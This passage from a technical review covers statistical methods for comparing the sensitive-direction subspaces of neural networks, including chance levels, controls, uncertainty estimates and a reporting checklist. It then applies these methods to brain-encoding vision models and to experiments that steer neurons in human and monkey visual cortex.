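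An error of $10^{-8}$ in a cosine doesn't affect the overlap scores, which are averages that we report to two decimal places. Sines are useful when we need the angle itself, for example when we test a fast approximate decomposition against an exact one. Rounding can also push a cosine slightly above 1, where the inverse cosine is undefined. *Compact but Moving* sets such values to 1.

Errors matter more when the vectors that define a subspace are nearly dependent. Björck and Golub show that a relative error in the original matrix can change the angles by roughly that error multiplied by the matrix's condition number, the ratio of its largest singular value to its smallest. With a condition number of 1,000, rounding the Jacobian to 32 bits shifts the angles by less than a hundredth of a degree, but an error of 0.1% can make the weakest direction arbitrary. In their tests, which used arithmetic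 with 27 binary digits, the largest error in a cosine grew from 0.00000005 for a pair of 5-dimensional subspaces to 0.00008 for a 17-dimensional pair, because the polynomials they used become nearly dependent as their number grows.

Vectors of very different lengths can make the condition number large without making the subspace uncertain. Björck and Golub recommend scaling them all to length 1 before computing the condition number. For voxel gradients, this keeps the number from being large only because some voxels are more responsive than others.

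### Following sensitive directions in a recurrent network

*Compact but Moving*, published in September 2026, applies both projection energy and the mean squared cosine to recurrent world models, networks that keep a running internal state and use it to predict what happens next. The world is a simulated square arena where two discs bounce off each other and the walls. The network's state has 192 numbers. Earlier work had found that adding a single correction to the state, restricted to a four-dimensional subspace, could make the network predict as if a disc had a different velocity.

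The study tested whether the correction stays in that subspace as the network runs on, using the projection energy of the correction scaled to length 1. After one step, the original subspace contained only 0.8% to 13.7% of the correction's squared length in the three networks tested. But the Jacobian of each step shows where the four original directions should have moved. The subspace spanned by the moved directions contained 86.9% to 97.4% of the squared length after one step and 87.8% to 98.3% after twelve. The structure had mostly turned rather than vanished, which a comparison with the original subspace alone would have missed.

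The study used the mean squared cosine for a separate test of whether the correction makes the network sensitive to the same things as observing the new velocity would. It computed the derivatives of 64 predicted values, the positions and velocities of both discs over the next eight steps, with respect to the 192 numbers of the state. It computed them at the original state, the corrected state and the state the network reaches when it observes the altered velocity itself (the observed state). The study chose $k$ by applying the 90% rule to the observed state and used the same $k$ for all comparisons within each case. All three states belong to one network, so their directions share the same coordinates.

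The gain in the table is the overlap between the corrected and observed states minus the overlap between the original and observed states. The separation is 1 minus the overlap between the corrected and original states. Each entry is a median over 64 cases.

| Network | Does the new velocity change collisions? | Gain | Separation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | 0.092 | 0.235 |
| 1 | Yes | 0.082 | 0.066 |
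| 2 | No | 0.096 | 0.098 |
| 2 | Yes | 0.098 | 0.097 |
| 3 | No | 0.004 | 0.017 |
| 3 | Yes | 0.006 | 0.023 |

The gain was positive in all six groups, which met the study's criterion for support. But the evidence from network 3 is weak. The gains there are tiny, and in the cases without changed collisions, only 34 of the 64 individual gains (53%) were positive.

*Compact but Moving* warns against treating the gain divided by the separation as the share of the change that went in the right direction, because the two quantities are not parts of a single distance. In the table, that share would be about 125% for network 1 with changed collisions.

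The paper also cautions that similar leading subspaces don't imply the same internal computation. A second measure, the distance between the full Jacobians, includes the singular values and output directions that the score omits. By that measure, the correction moved the network closer to the observed state in five of the six groups and very slightly further away in the sixth, which had only 34 positive gains.

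To check the Jacobians, the study perturbed the state along 52 directions in each of 32 cases per network, with a step one-tenth the size of the correction. The directions ranked almost identically by predicted and actual effect, with median correlations above 0.999. A full-sized correction was too large for the linear approximation. The median prediction error ranged from 19% to 116% of the actual change across the six groups, and an error of 116% is larger than the error from predicting no change.

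## Deciding whether a score is high or low

The overlap scores all run from 0 to 1, but each has its own chance level, the value that unrelated directions would give. Suppose we compare two image models that take 150,528 pixel values as input, using 50 directions from each, and get a score of 0.01. That is 30 times the chance level if the score is a projection energy, but below the chance level if it is a mean principal cosine.

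### What random directions would score

The simplest chance level comes from directions that are uniformly random, so that every direction in the $p$-dimensional input space is equally likely. For the leading cosine, only the angle between the two directions matters, so we can take model A's direction to be the first coordinate axis. The cosine is then the first coordinate of model B's unit vector. The squares of that vector's $p$ coordinates add up to 1 and are equal on average, so each averages $1/p$. Cai, Fan and Jiang (2013), in *Distributions of Angles in Random Packing on Spheres*, give the exact distribution of the angle and show that it approaches a bell curve around 90 degrees as $p$ grows. The cosine therefore has a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt p$, and its average absolute value is about 0.8 times that:

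$$E|\cos\theta|\approx\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi p}}.$$

For 150,528 pixel values, this is 0.0021.

Each of the $k$ squared cosines in the projection energy also averages $1/p$, so the chance level is exactly $k/p$, or 0.0003 for 50 directions. The mean squared principal cosine is an average of projection energies, so it has the same chance level.

The mean principal cosine is higher because principal angles come from a search for the closest pairs. Aubrun (2021), in *Principal angles between random subspaces and polynomials in two free projections*, derived the distribution of the angles for large $p$. When $k$ is much smaller than $p$, the formula implies that a graph of how often each cosine occurs is a quarter circle, starting at 0 and ending at $2\sqrt{k/p}$. The average of a quarter circle of radius $R$ is $4R/3\pi$, so

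$$\text{mean principal cosine}\approx\frac{8}{3\pi}\sqrt{\frac kp}\approx0.85\sqrt{\frac kp}.$$

For two random 50-dimensional subspaces in a space of 150,528 pixel values, the mean cosine of the principal angles is about 0.0155. The largest cosine is about 0.036, so even the closest principal vectors are about 88 degrees apart.

If $k$ is a sizeable fraction of $p$, we need the full formula. Writing $a=k/p$, for $a$ below one half, Aubrun's distribution gives an average of

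$$\frac{1}{\pi a}\left[2\sqrt{a(1-a)}-(1-2a)\arctan\frac{2\sqrt{a(1-a)}}{1-2a}\right].$$

As $a$ approaches one half, the mean principal cosine approaches $2/\pi$, or about 0.64. Many readers would call that high, but it is the value for two unrelated subspaces that each fill half the space. The formula is a limit for large $p$, but it is accurate for small spaces too. *Probabilistic Schubert Calculus* (2016) gives the exact distribution for two planes in four dimensions, which has an average of 0.627.

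The table gives the chance levels for $k=50$ in spaces of different sizes.

| Dimensions | Leading cosine | Projection energy | Mean principal cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150,528 | 0.0021 | 0.0003 | 0.0155 |
| 10,000 | 0.008 | 0.005 | 0.06 |
| 1,000 | 0.025 | 0.05 | 0.19 |
| 100 | 0.08 | 0.5 | 0.64 |

Chance levels are often high in studies of small neural populations. In *Scaling Properties of Dimensionality Reduction for Neural Populations and Network Models*, Williamson, Cowley and colleagues (2016) tested whether the main patterns of shared activity in monkey visual cortex stay the same as more neurons enter the analysis. They compared five patterns at a time, over the same 20 neurons, and plotted the angles between random vectors, with their standard deviation, beside the measured angles. This baseline is useful because random five-dimensional subspaces of a 20-dimensional space have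 a mean principal cosine of about 0.44.

The scores also differ in how much they vary by chance. For one pair of unrelated models at one image, the standard deviation is about 75% of the average for the leading cosine, 20% for projection energy with $k=50$, and 3% for the mean squared principal cosine. About 5% of random pairs have a leading cosine above 0.005. The highest cosine tends to increase as more pairs are compared, and Cai and colleagues work out how it grows with the number of random vectors. Among the 91 pairs formed by 14 unrelated models, the highest leading cosine at a single image is typically about 0.007, over three times the average.

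A score can be well above chance and still be tiny. In 150,528 dimensions, a cosine of 0.01 between the two models' leading directions is almost four standard deviations from zero, but only 0.01% of the squared length of one direction lies along the other.

### Why image gradients are not uniformly random

A uniformly random direction looks like television static. It changes all parts of the image and all colour channels equally, with as much fine detail as the pixels allow. The gradients of image models are more restricted, and two models can share these restrictions without having learned anything in common.

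Shared preprocessing alone can raise the score. If both models begin by averaging each 2-by-2 block of pixels, all their sensitive directions lie in a space with a quarter as many dimensions. This doubles the chance level of the leading cosine and quadruples that of projection energy. Chance levels also rise if both models respond mainly to the same part of the image. When two otherwise random patterns cover the same tenth of the pixels, their expected cosine is about three times as high as when they cover the whole image.

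The effective dimension summarises such restrictions in one number. Suppose we collect gradients from many images and find the perpendicular axes along which they vary independently. If $w_i$ is their variance along axis $i$, and the gradients average to zero, then

$$p_{\text{eff}}=\frac{(w_1+\dots+w_p)^2}{w_1^2+\dots+w_p^2}.$$

Two independent gradients have an expected squared inner product of $\sum w_i^2$, while the product of their expected squared lengths is $(\sum w_i)^2$. Their average squared cosine is therefore about $1/p_{\text{eff}}$, compared with $1/p$ for uniformly random directions.

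Uneven frequency content can make the effective dimension much smaller than the number of pixels. In photographs, power falls roughly as the inverse square of spatial frequency, so coarse patterns dominate. A random grey pattern with this spectrum on a grid of 224 by 224 pixels (50,176 in total) has an effective dimension of only about 180. The typical (root-mean-square) cosine between two such patterns is 0.07, compared with 0.004 for static. Network gradients may not have this spectrum, and those of standard networks often look much more like noise, so the effective dimension has to be estimated from the models themselves.

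If the effective dimension were 1,000, the chance levels would be those in the third row of the table. A leading cosine of 0.02 would then be slightly below chance, even though it is ten times the chance level for uniformly random directions. Models with smoother gradients have a higher chance level, so a study that compares robustified with standard networks needs a separate baseline for each group.

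The effective dimension is only a rough guide for whole subspaces. Suppose every gradient is a mixture of the same ten strong patterns plus weak noise. The span of 50 such gradients contains the ten patterns almost exactly, so about ten of the 50 principal cosines between any two of these subspaces are close to 1, and the mean of all 50 is at least 0.2. The formulas can't reproduce these angles with any single value of the dimension. It is safer to build artificial subspaces with realistic properties and score them.

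A score far above that of uniformly random subspaces doesn't show why the subspaces overlap. *A Low-Rank Subspace Analysis of LLM Interventions* (Sharma, Schroeder de Witt et al., 2026) represents each of five kinds of refused request, such as harmful or copyright-related ones, by a two-dimensional subspace of a language model's activations. In Llama-3-8B, the mean squared principal cosine between kinds was 0.83, while random subspaces scored about 0.0005, as $k/p$ predicts. But all five kinds involve the same decision to refuse or comply, and removing the two components most correlated with this decision lowered the overlap to 0.67. Both figures are more than a thousand times chance, so comparing them with chance couldn't have shown that part of the overlap came from the shared decision.

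### Controls that keep some of the structure

A better control keeps the ordinary properties of the gradients and destroys only the agreement that we want to test. Four controls suit encoding models:

| Control | What it keeps | What it destroys |
|---|---|---|
| Randomised phases | Frequency spectrum and colour | Position and shape |
| Mismatched images | Each model's typical gradients | Agreement specific to an image |
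| Untrained networks | Architecture and preprocessing | Whatever the networks learned from data |
| Shuffled responses | Trained features and fitting procedure | The link between images and brain responses |

To randomise phases, we take the Fourier transform of a model's sensitive direction, add a random phase at each frequency, and transform back. (Opposite frequencies need opposite phases, or the pixel values won't be real numbers.) If we add the same phases to all $k$ directions and all three colour channels, the directions stay perpendicular and keep their colours. But the procedure spreads each pattern over the whole image, so if both models are most sensitive around the same face, the control score will be too low. We can avoid most of this problem by using a wavelet transform, which describes the frequency content of each part of an image separately. Flipping the signs of its coefficients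 at random roughly preserves where a pattern is strong and how fine it is.

Shuffling individual pixels is less useful for measuring overlap. It destroys the frequency spectrum, so shuffled pixels would be almost as easy a comparison as static. McNeal and Ratan Murty compared their attacks with shuffled noise of the same magnitude, which is a sensible control for how much a model's response changes.

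For the mismatched-image control, we compare model A's directions at one image with model B's at another. This needs no new Jacobians, and 1,000 images provide 999,000 mismatched pairs. The inverse of the average squared leading cosine over these pairs is also an estimate of the effective dimension. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) uses the same idea to calibrate similarity scores for activations. It repeatedly permutes which sample in one model goes with which in the other, and recomputes the score each time. The permuted scores supply both a baseline and a p-value, the share of them that are at least as high as the real score. (Counting the real score among them prevents a p-value of zero, so 999 permutations can give a p-value no lower than 0.001.)

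This control counts any agreement that is the same for every image as chance. If two models are always most sensitive to the same pattern, their matched and mismatched scores will both be 1. It is therefore best to report both scores, since a high mismatched score may come from shared image statistics or from a sensitivity the models share across images. The other controls can help distinguish these causes.

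Untrained networks show how much overlap comes from architecture. Researchers have used a similar test on saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that matter most to a network's output and often use its gradient. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) re-initialised the layers of trained networks, either one after another or independently, and measured how far the maps changed. It also compared gradient maps with random noise and found an average similarity within 0.002 of zero on all four measures. Almost any map would score above a baseline so close to zero, so the re-initialised networks are a much more demanding test.

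An encoding model needs a new readout after its network is re-initialised, because the old readout was fitted to different features. The two re-initialised networks should also have different random weights. This control is still imperfect because training can change the frequency spectrum of the gradients, so it works best alongside a control that matches the spectrum of the trained models.

To shuffle the responses, we reassign the brain recordings to the wrong training images and refit both readouts. We keep each image's 50 voxel values together to preserve the correlations between voxels. If the overlap is as high as before, it comes from the networks' features and isn't evidence about the brain. With the same shuffle, both models still have a common target, even though it no longer matches the images. Using a different shuffle for each model removes this common target. The difference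 in overlap between the two versions shows how much comes from fitting the same numbers.

Once we have a suitable control, we can rescale the score. If $s$ is the observed score and $s_0$ is the average control score, then

$$\frac{s-s_0}{1-s_0}$$

is 0 at the control level and 1 for a perfect score. A mean principal cosine of 0.30 becomes 0.29 with a control of 0.0155, but only 0.14 with a control of 0.19. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* likewise keeps the maximum at 1. Rescaling makes scores easier to compare, but readers still need the raw score and the control to check it.

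### How high a score could realistically be

A study also needs an upper reference, like the split-half ceiling described earlier. For comparisons between architectures, the most informative one is usually the overlap between two networks with the same architecture and training data but different random seeds.

Even networks this closely related can have quite different gradients. *FlyHack* (Dhawan, 2026) examined flyvis, a model of the fruit fly's visual system whose wiring follows a map of the fly's brain. Flyvis has 50 trained versions with the same architecture and training objective, and the average cosine between their input gradients was only 0.14. For pairs of ordinary convolutional networks of the same size, trained on the same task with different seeds, the average was −0.08. Positive and negative cosines can cancel in these averages, so the average absolute cosine could be considerably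 higher. The convolutional figure comes from only three pairs of networks, each tested with four stimuli, which is too few to establish that such networks generally have different gradients. But the flyvis figure is enough to show that a shared architecture and objective don't guarantee similar gradients.

Comparing networks that differ only in their random seed also shows how much the seed affects the score. *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (2021) compared the layers of BERT language models trained from different seeds, averaging over five pairs. With one measure of activation similarity, changing the seed could affect the score more than a large change of layer within one network. With another measure, centred kernel alignment, layer 7 of one network was more similar to layer 7 of the other network than to layers 4 and 10 of its own. If the seed strongly affects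 a score, a low value between two architectures can't be attributed to the architectures.

With encoding models, noise in the brain recordings also limits the overlap. To measure this, we can split the training images in half, fit a readout to each half using the same network, and score the overlap between the two models. Each readout is fit to only half the data, so this score is somewhat too low as a reference for models fit to all of it. But if the overlap is 0.5, much of the disagreement between different networks could come from noisy readouts.

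The third reference compares the model with itself on a slightly changed image. We add noise too faint to notice and compare the sensitive directions before and after. If they change a lot, the Jacobian describes the model's behaviour only very close to the original image, and we shouldn't expect another model to match it closely. Shifting the image by a pixel is a poor substitute for adding noise, because the model's sensitive direction may shift with the image, and a noise-like pattern has a cosine near zero with a copy of itself shifted by one pixel.

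These references can also set the top of the scale. Dividing $s-s_0$ by $s_1-s_0$, where $s_1$ is the upper reference, gives the share of the attainable overlap that two models reach. For a score of $s=0.30$, a control of $s_0=0.19$ and an upper reference of $s_1=0.60$, the share is 27%. The share becomes unreliable when $s_1$ is close to $s_0$, because a small error in either then changes it a lot.

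Ma, Rizzoglio and colleagues used both a control and an upper reference in *Using adversarial networks to extend brain computer interface decoding accuracy over time* (2023). Electrodes in a monkey's motor cortex pick up different neurons as the weeks pass, so the researchers tested methods that transform later recordings to resemble those of the first day. One test compared ten-dimensional subspaces of activity before and after the transformation. For the control, they shuffled the timing of each neuron's spikes, which preserves its firing statistics but destroys its correlations with other neurons. They made 10,000 pairs of subspaces from the shuffled data and counted an angle as smaller than chance only if it was below the 0.1st percentile. For the upper reference, they compared the even-numbered and odd-numbered trials of the first day. After the best method's transformation, the subspaces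 from different days overlapped strongly.

The shuffled recordings are a better control than random subspaces. With 96 electrodes, two random ten-dimensional subspaces have a mean principal cosine of about 0.28. Very active neurons can raise the mean cosine between two days' recordings above that, because they tend to dominate the subspace on both days even if the activity is otherwise unrelated.

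### How certain the score is

A study with 1,000 images, 50 directions and 91 pairs of models produces millions of principal angles, but they aren't independent, because a pair's 50 angles at one image come from the same two Jacobians. To estimate how the average would change with other images, we should bootstrap whole images. Every pair of models should use the same resampled images, so that an unusual image affects them all, as it did in the data. If some images are near-copies, such as frames from one video, we should resample whole videos instead.

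The bootstrap should repeat every step that depends on the resampled data. Sharma and colleagues resampled their training examples and redid the centring, the removal of the decision components and the estimation of the subspaces. They describe the subspaces as highly reproducible because the mean overlaps in three models were 0.69, 0.40 and 0.33, hundreds of times the chance level. A test of stability should instead compare these figures with the overlaps between different kinds of request, which averaged 0.67, 0.27 and 0.33 in the same models. If the bootstrap figures compare each kind with a resampled version of itself, then in the first and third models a subspace overlapped with its resampled version about as much as with the subspace for another kind of request.

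Resampling images doesn't show how the result would change with other models. For that, the models are the unit, and the pairs are not independent because each model belongs to many of them. With 14 models, one network with unusual gradients lowers 13 of the 91 scores. To see how much this matters, write the score of models $i$ and $j$ as $\mu+a_i+a_j+e_{ij}$, where $a_i$ is the effect of model $i$ and $e_{ij}$ is specific to the pair. The variance of the average over all pairs is

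$$\frac{4\,\mathrm{Var}(a)}{n}+\frac{2\,\mathrm{Var}(e)}{n(n-1)}.$$

If the two variances are equal, the standard error for 14 models is three times what we would get by treating the 91 scores as independent.

One remedy is to leave out each model in turn and see how far the average moves. Another is to bootstrap the models, skipping any pair made of two copies of the same model, since that pair would score 1. To compare two groups, such as robustified and standard networks, we can randomly reassign the group labels among the models and recompute the difference. Shuffling the labels of pairs instead would wrongly treat the pairs as independent again. Small groups limit how low the p-value can be. For example, there are only 20 ways to divide six models into two labelled groups of three, so the p-value can't be lower than 0.05.

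Regression models with random effects can also handle grouped data. Ma and colleagues compared their methods in 2,361 samples, using a random effect for the type of task. This accounts for some tasks being harder than others, but not for the many samples that share a recording day. Overlap scores need a random effect for each of the two networks in a pair. If several networks are variants of one architecture, the right unit may be that family rather than the individual network.

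### A reporting checklist

A paper that reports subspace overlap should give readers the following:

- The input space and its units, the responses, $p$, $k$ and the rule that set $k$.
- The exact formula for each score, including whether it averages cosines or squared cosines and which model's direction it projects.
- The uniformly random chance level, and at least one control that keeps the frequency spectrum or the models' typical gradients.
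- The score for two seeds of one architecture and, for encoding models, for two readouts of one network.
- The raw scores beside any rescaled ones, with the distribution of principal angles.
- The number of images, models and model families, and which of these the confidence intervals resample.

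## What the comparison has found in models of vision

The main study to apply all three overlap scores to vision models is by McNeal and Ratan Murty, and it is the source of the running example. They report that standard networks share almost none of their sensitive directions, and that networks trained to resist adversarial attacks share more. They also argue that these more robust networks capture the directions the human visual system is sensitive to. Experiments on people and monkeys provide some evidence for this last claim, which can't be tested on models alone.

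### The models and the brain recordings

The recordings come from the Natural Scenes Dataset, a public collection of high-resolution brain scans of people looking at photographs. McNeal and Ratan Murty used four people's responses to 1,000 photographs, fitting the models on 485 and testing them on the other 515. (In slides from a later talk, McNeal mentions 515 photographs and eight people, so the talk may describe a slightly different analysis.) They studied three regions of visual cortex. The fusiform face area responds most to faces, the extrastriate body area to bodies, and the parahippocampal place area to scenes.

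Eight of the 14 networks are convolutional, including AlexNet, VGG16 and ResNet-50. Three are vision transformers, and three learned from images and text together. For each person and region, McNeal and Ratan Murty chose the most predictive layer from the second half of the network. They then fitted the readout with ridge regression, a form of linear regression that penalises large weights.

They also tested versions of ResNet-50 made robust by training on adversarially perturbed images, so that small changes to an image move the output less. Four of these versions differ in the maximum length of the training perturbations, which was 0.1, 1, 3 or 5.

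The standard models' accuracies were nearly identical, with a variance of 0.001 after scaling by the highest value. Their sensitivities to a targeted perturbation of length 5 differed much more. VGG16 was very sensitive, BLIP2 was the least sensitive of the standard networks, and the robustified networks were even less so. McNeal and Ratan Murty describe the robustified networks as about as accurate as the others, but in 2024 McNeal and colleagues found that adversarial training reduced the accuracy of brain predictions. They also found that sparse readouts, which use few of a network's features, typically made a model less sensitive, so sensitivity depends on the readout as well as the network.

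### How far one model's perturbation moves another

McNeal and Ratan Murty first tested transfer by computing a perturbation from one model and measuring its effect on another. They averaged the predicted responses of the 50 best voxels and took a single step of length 5 along the gradient of this average. The gradient is a weighted sum of the Jacobian's rows, so it lies in the perturbation subspace. It is the leading direction only if a step along that direction changes all 50 predicted responses by the same amount.

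The results form a matrix with a column for each source model and a row for each target. Perturbations strongly affected their own source model but had little effect on other standard models. The pattern was the same when the limit applied to each pixel instead of the total length. Perturbations from robustified models affected other models somewhat more than those from standard models did, but still had their strongest effect on their own source. Perturbations from standard models hardly affected the robustified ones. The paper shows the matrix as a colour map and does not give its values in the text.

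The asymmetry in how perturbations transfer between standard and robustified models is weak evidence about how their gradient directions compare. To first order, the effect of a perturbation along one model's gradient on the other model is the product of the perturbation's length, the length of the other model's gradient, and the cosine between the two gradients. The cosine is the same both ways, so if a standard model's gradient is ten times as long as a robustified model's, the robustified model's perturbation will affect the standard model ten times as much as a perturbation of equal length in the other direction, whatever the cosine is.

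The paper's plot of each model's "transfer strength to other models" is also ambiguous. The caption defines this strength as the average of the model's row in the matrix, excluding the diagonal cell. But the rows are the targets, so this average would measure how much other models' perturbations affect the model. Measuring its transfer to others would require a column average.

### The overlap scores

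McNeal and Ratan Murty then compared the 50-dimensional perturbation subspaces. In the text, they describe the results for standard models only in words, calling the leading cosine "near zero", the mean principal cosine "low" and the projection energy "minimal". The robustified models' subspaces overlapped more with one another, but only modestly with those of the standard models.

The paper gives no chance level for any of these scores. Its transfer tests include random noise as a control, but the subspace comparison has no equivalent control. With this many pixels, a score can look like zero and still be well above chance, so the description could apply either to models that share nothing or to models that share a little.

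Without the overlap between two readouts of the same network as an upper reference, we can't tell how much of the difference between architectures is noise from fitting the readouts. This matters most for the claim that each architecture has its own way of predicting the brain. Whatever the source of the difference, if the leading cosine is near zero, the most effective small change for one model is a poor choice for another, and the transfer tests show the same result.

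### Other explanations for the robustified models' overlap

The robustified models are all ResNet-50s with the same learning rule, while the standard models have many different architectures and kinds of training. So the comparison is between six pairs of very similar networks and 91 pairs of mostly dissimilar ones. The shared architecture could easily account for some of the extra overlap, although the flyvis networks showed that it doesn't guarantee similar gradients.

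McNeal and Ratan Murty's models would allow a partial check of whether architecture or robustness is responsible. One of the 14 standard networks is an ordinary ResNet-50, and the weakest robustified version was trained on perturbations only a fiftieth as long as those in the transfer test. These two should overlap about as much as the versions trained at 3 and 5 if the architecture is responsible, but if robustness is, the overlap should grow with the strength of the adversarial training. The paper's text doesn't break the scores down this way.

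A better check would use a second robustified architecture. Studies of model sensitivity sometimes repeat their measurements on another network to control for effects specific to one network. For example, *A multi-scale information geometry reveals the structure of mutual information* (2026) fits the same kind of readout to an Inception network and a ResNet-50, with similar accuracy.

Smoother gradients could also explain the overlap, because they raise the overlap expected by chance. Robustified networks tend to be sensitive to coarse patterns that follow the shapes in an image. The control with randomised phases would show how much of their overlap comes from smoothness alone.

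Smoothness may also be part of what makes a model resemble the brain, so treating it purely as a nuisance could be a mistake. But a model could have smooth gradients without being sensitive to the right coarse patterns, and a comparison between models can't detect this.

### Fixing the effect instead of the size

A perturbation of length 5 barely changes a robustified model's response, so it reveals little about what the model is sensitive to. McNeal and Ratan Murty therefore lengthened each perturbation until it changed its source model's response by about 1, and then applied it to the other models.

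The robustified models needed much larger perturbations, and these transferred reliably to other models, especially other robustified ones. The changes were visible and fit the brain region whose response was being predicted. Perturbations for the face area made an image look more or less like a face, and those for the body area emphasised or removed body parts. Raising the predicted response of the place area turned people into background, and lowering it blurred or erased parts of the scene. Perturbations from standard models were too small to change the image visibly, even for BLIP2.

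McNeal and Ratan Murty suggest that perturbations that work on many models may reflect what the visual system encodes. In the talk, they pose this as a question, "Possibly the brain-like coding axis?"

But larger perturbations transfer better even when the directions hardly match. Take the earlier pair, in which the standard model's gradient is ten times as long, and suppose that the cosine is 0.1. A robustified perturbation that changes its own model by 1 has to be ten times as long as the standard model's. To first order, it will then change the standard model by $10\times0.1=1$, which is perfect transfer. The standard model's perturbation will change the robustified one by only 0.01. (The perturbations may be too large for the linear approximation, so real effects could differ.)

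To rule out size as the explanation, McNeal and Ratan Murty compared the robustified perturbations with random noise of the same size, which had less effect. The direction therefore matters, but almost any structured pattern might have more effect than random noise, which is nearly perpendicular to every model's gradient. A more informative control would be to enlarge a standard model's perturbation to the same size and test whether it transfers equally well.

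A simpler reason to expect transfer from these images is that all the models accurately predict responses to ordinary photographs, so they all predict a stronger response in the face area when a photograph contains a face. If a perturbation visibly adds a face, every model should predict a stronger response. The test would then show that the models all predict stronger responses to faces, which their accuracy on photographs had already shown. Robustified models are still useful because they can find such changes from their own gradients, without a separate image generator.

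The study did not show these images to anyone in a scanner, so it has no measurements of how a brain responds to the perturbations. McNeal and Ratan Murty list this among the study's limitations and present the images as predictions for future experiments. The models' predictions come from real recordings, but the title's "brain-like" goes further than the data.

### What people can see

Berardino and colleagues had tested models against human sensitivity eight years earlier. For six photographs, they computed the distortions that each model predicted would be most and least noticeable. In each trial, an observer saw a photograph and a distorted copy for one second each and chose the one that looked more distorted. After 120 trials per distortion, Berardino and colleagues estimated the threshold, the strength at which the observer was right 75% of the time.

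The score is the logarithm of people's threshold for the distortion the model predicts to be least noticeable divided by their threshold for the one it predicts to be most noticeable, averaged over photographs and observers. It is 0 if people see both equally well. A high score means people are much more sensitive to the model's leading direction than to the direction to which the model is least sensitive.

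The first experiment used ten observers and six layers of VGG16, a network trained to recognise objects. Early layers matched human sensitivity better than deep ones. The distortions that the deeper layers predicted would be most noticeable were easier to see, but so, generally, were those they predicted would be least noticeable. This suggests that the deep layers are insensitive to changes that people notice. Berardino and colleagues suggest that training may have made the network insensitive to too many changes, or that its architecture may force this, since the last layer they tested has fewer outputs than the image has pixels.

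A layer like that has many directions with a singular value of zero, all tied for least noticeable. The algorithm starts from random noise and selects among them arbitrarily, so it may return a noise-like pattern that people see easily, even if the layer is also insensitive to patterns that people can't see. The layer's score depends partly on which direction the algorithm happens to return.

The second experiment, with 19 observers, compared models fitted to human ratings of image quality. The winning 12-parameter model mentioned earlier imitates the lateral geniculate nucleus, a relay between the eye and the cortex. It includes gain control, which divides each local response by the average brightness or contrast around it. Berardino and colleagues also tested simpler versions of it. One version correlated less well with the quality ratings than the convolutional network did (0.74 versus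 0.86), but it did significantly better in the distortion test. All three versions with gain control beat the convolutional network and every layer of VGG16.

The distortion test uses only two directions per photograph, so it can't show how much of a model's perturbation subspace matters to human vision. Two models could also score equally well even if their leading directions were perpendicular, as long as people were sensitive to both.

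### Driving neurons in monkeys

The most direct evidence about standard and robustified models comes from recordings in macaques. In *Parametric control along the encoding axes of IT neurons uncovers hidden differences* (2025), Prince, Wang and colleagues recorded from electrodes in face-selective patches of inferotemporal cortex (IT), a late stage of visual processing. They compared two encoding models, one built on a standard ResNet-50 and one on a robustified ResNet-50, so architecture can't explain a difference between them.

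Prince and colleagues fitted both models to each recording site's responses to 800 photographs. At many sites the two models were almost equally accurate on new photographs. The researchers chose the five most reliable sites and ten starting photographs. For each site and photograph, they used each model to make a series of 11 versions that should move the site's response in even steps from below its original level to above it. The method, called feature accentuation, follows the model's gradients but makes larger changes than a first-order analysis allows. They showed the monkey the images the next day.

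Prince and colleagues scored each series by the correlation between the intended and recorded responses. The table gives the average over starting photographs, with the standard deviation across the five sites.

| Monkey | Robustified ResNet-50 | Standard ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.855 ± 0.055 | 0.470 ± 0.116 |
| 2 | 0.711 ± 0.123 | 0.308 ± 0.189 |

The gap is about 0.4 in both animals. The standard model's images had some effect, so the neurons are at least somewhat sensitive to its directions. The robustified model mostly changed the contours of faces, and the standard model changed textures such as hair and fur.

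The correlation measures whether firing rises with the model's target. It doesn't show whether the change was as large as the model predicted, so a model whose images had half the intended effect could still have a correlation of 1.

They also made "controversial" images, for which one model predicted strong firing and the other predicted suppression. Only the robustified model's predictions correlated positively with the recordings. Binxu Wang's *Talk at VSS2025 Symposium Model-optimized stimuli* (2025) describes a version of this experiment with two kinds of readout, ridge regression and lasso (which sets many weights to zero). The neurons fired less in response to images designed to raise the standard model's prediction and lower the robustified model's, and more in response to images designed to do the reverse. This is stronger evidence than the difference in correlations, because the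 models made opposite predictions and the neurons' firing changed in the direction the robustified model predicted.

A larger experiment, which the group described in November 2025, makes it less likely that the advantage found with one pair of networks is peculiar to ResNet-50. *SfN 2025 Nanosymposium* (Wang, 2025) reports recordings from five macaques, in IT and the earlier visual areas V3 and V4, and compares ten networks. Most, apart from AlexNet, predicted responses to new photographs about equally well. The adversarially trained ResNet and the adversarially trained vision transformer both controlled the neurons consistently, with correlations above 0.8 at some sites. The abstract doesn't give averages for each network, so it is hard to say how large the advantage was outside the original pair.

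These experiments support the view that robustified models are sensitive to more of the image changes that the brain is sensitive to. But they don't measure the overlap between two models' perturbation subspaces, or between a model's subspace and the brain's. Each image series targets a single recording site, so it tests a path that starts along one gradient. The results also come from individual sites in monkeys, while McNeal and Ratan Murty modelled groups of voxels in people.

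### Why an accurate model can have the wrong directions

Wang, Prince and colleagues (2026), in *A Regression Theory of Dissociation between Brain Prediction and Control*, offer an explanation based on the readout, which predicts the response as a weighted sum of features. If a feature hardly varies across natural images, its weight has almost no effect on accuracy, so regression can get the weight badly wrong. But an image designed to change the prediction shifts the features in the direction of the weights, and a large wrong weight misdirects that shift.

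Suppose two features are uncorrelated across photographs and have variances of 100 and 0.01. One model gives them weights of 1 and 0, and another gives them weights of 1 and 5. The models' predictions have a correlation of 0.999, so no realistic test on photographs could separate them, but the cosine between their weights is only 0.20. The second model is most sensitive to a direction almost entirely along the second feature, which has no effect on the first model.

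In natural images, fine detail varies much less than coarse patterns. The theory therefore predicts that the errors will be mostly in fine detail. This agrees with the larger experiment, in which Wang and colleagues found that models that failed to control neurons tended to make fine-grained changes. Some of these models could still predict which images from other models would work, as we would expect if their weights were right for the coarse features and wrong for the fine ones.

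This theory could also account for some of the low overlap between McNeal and Ratan Murty's standard models. Their readouts were fitted to only 485 photographs, while a layer of ResNet-50 can have about 200,000 features. Ridge regression gives zero weight to combinations of features that never vary across those photographs, but the weights it gives to combinations that vary a little can still have large errors. According to the theory, the amount of data, the number of features and the noise in the recordings determine which weights are most error-prone. The 2024 finding that sparse readouts are typically less sensitive also suggests that the readout contributes to the problem.

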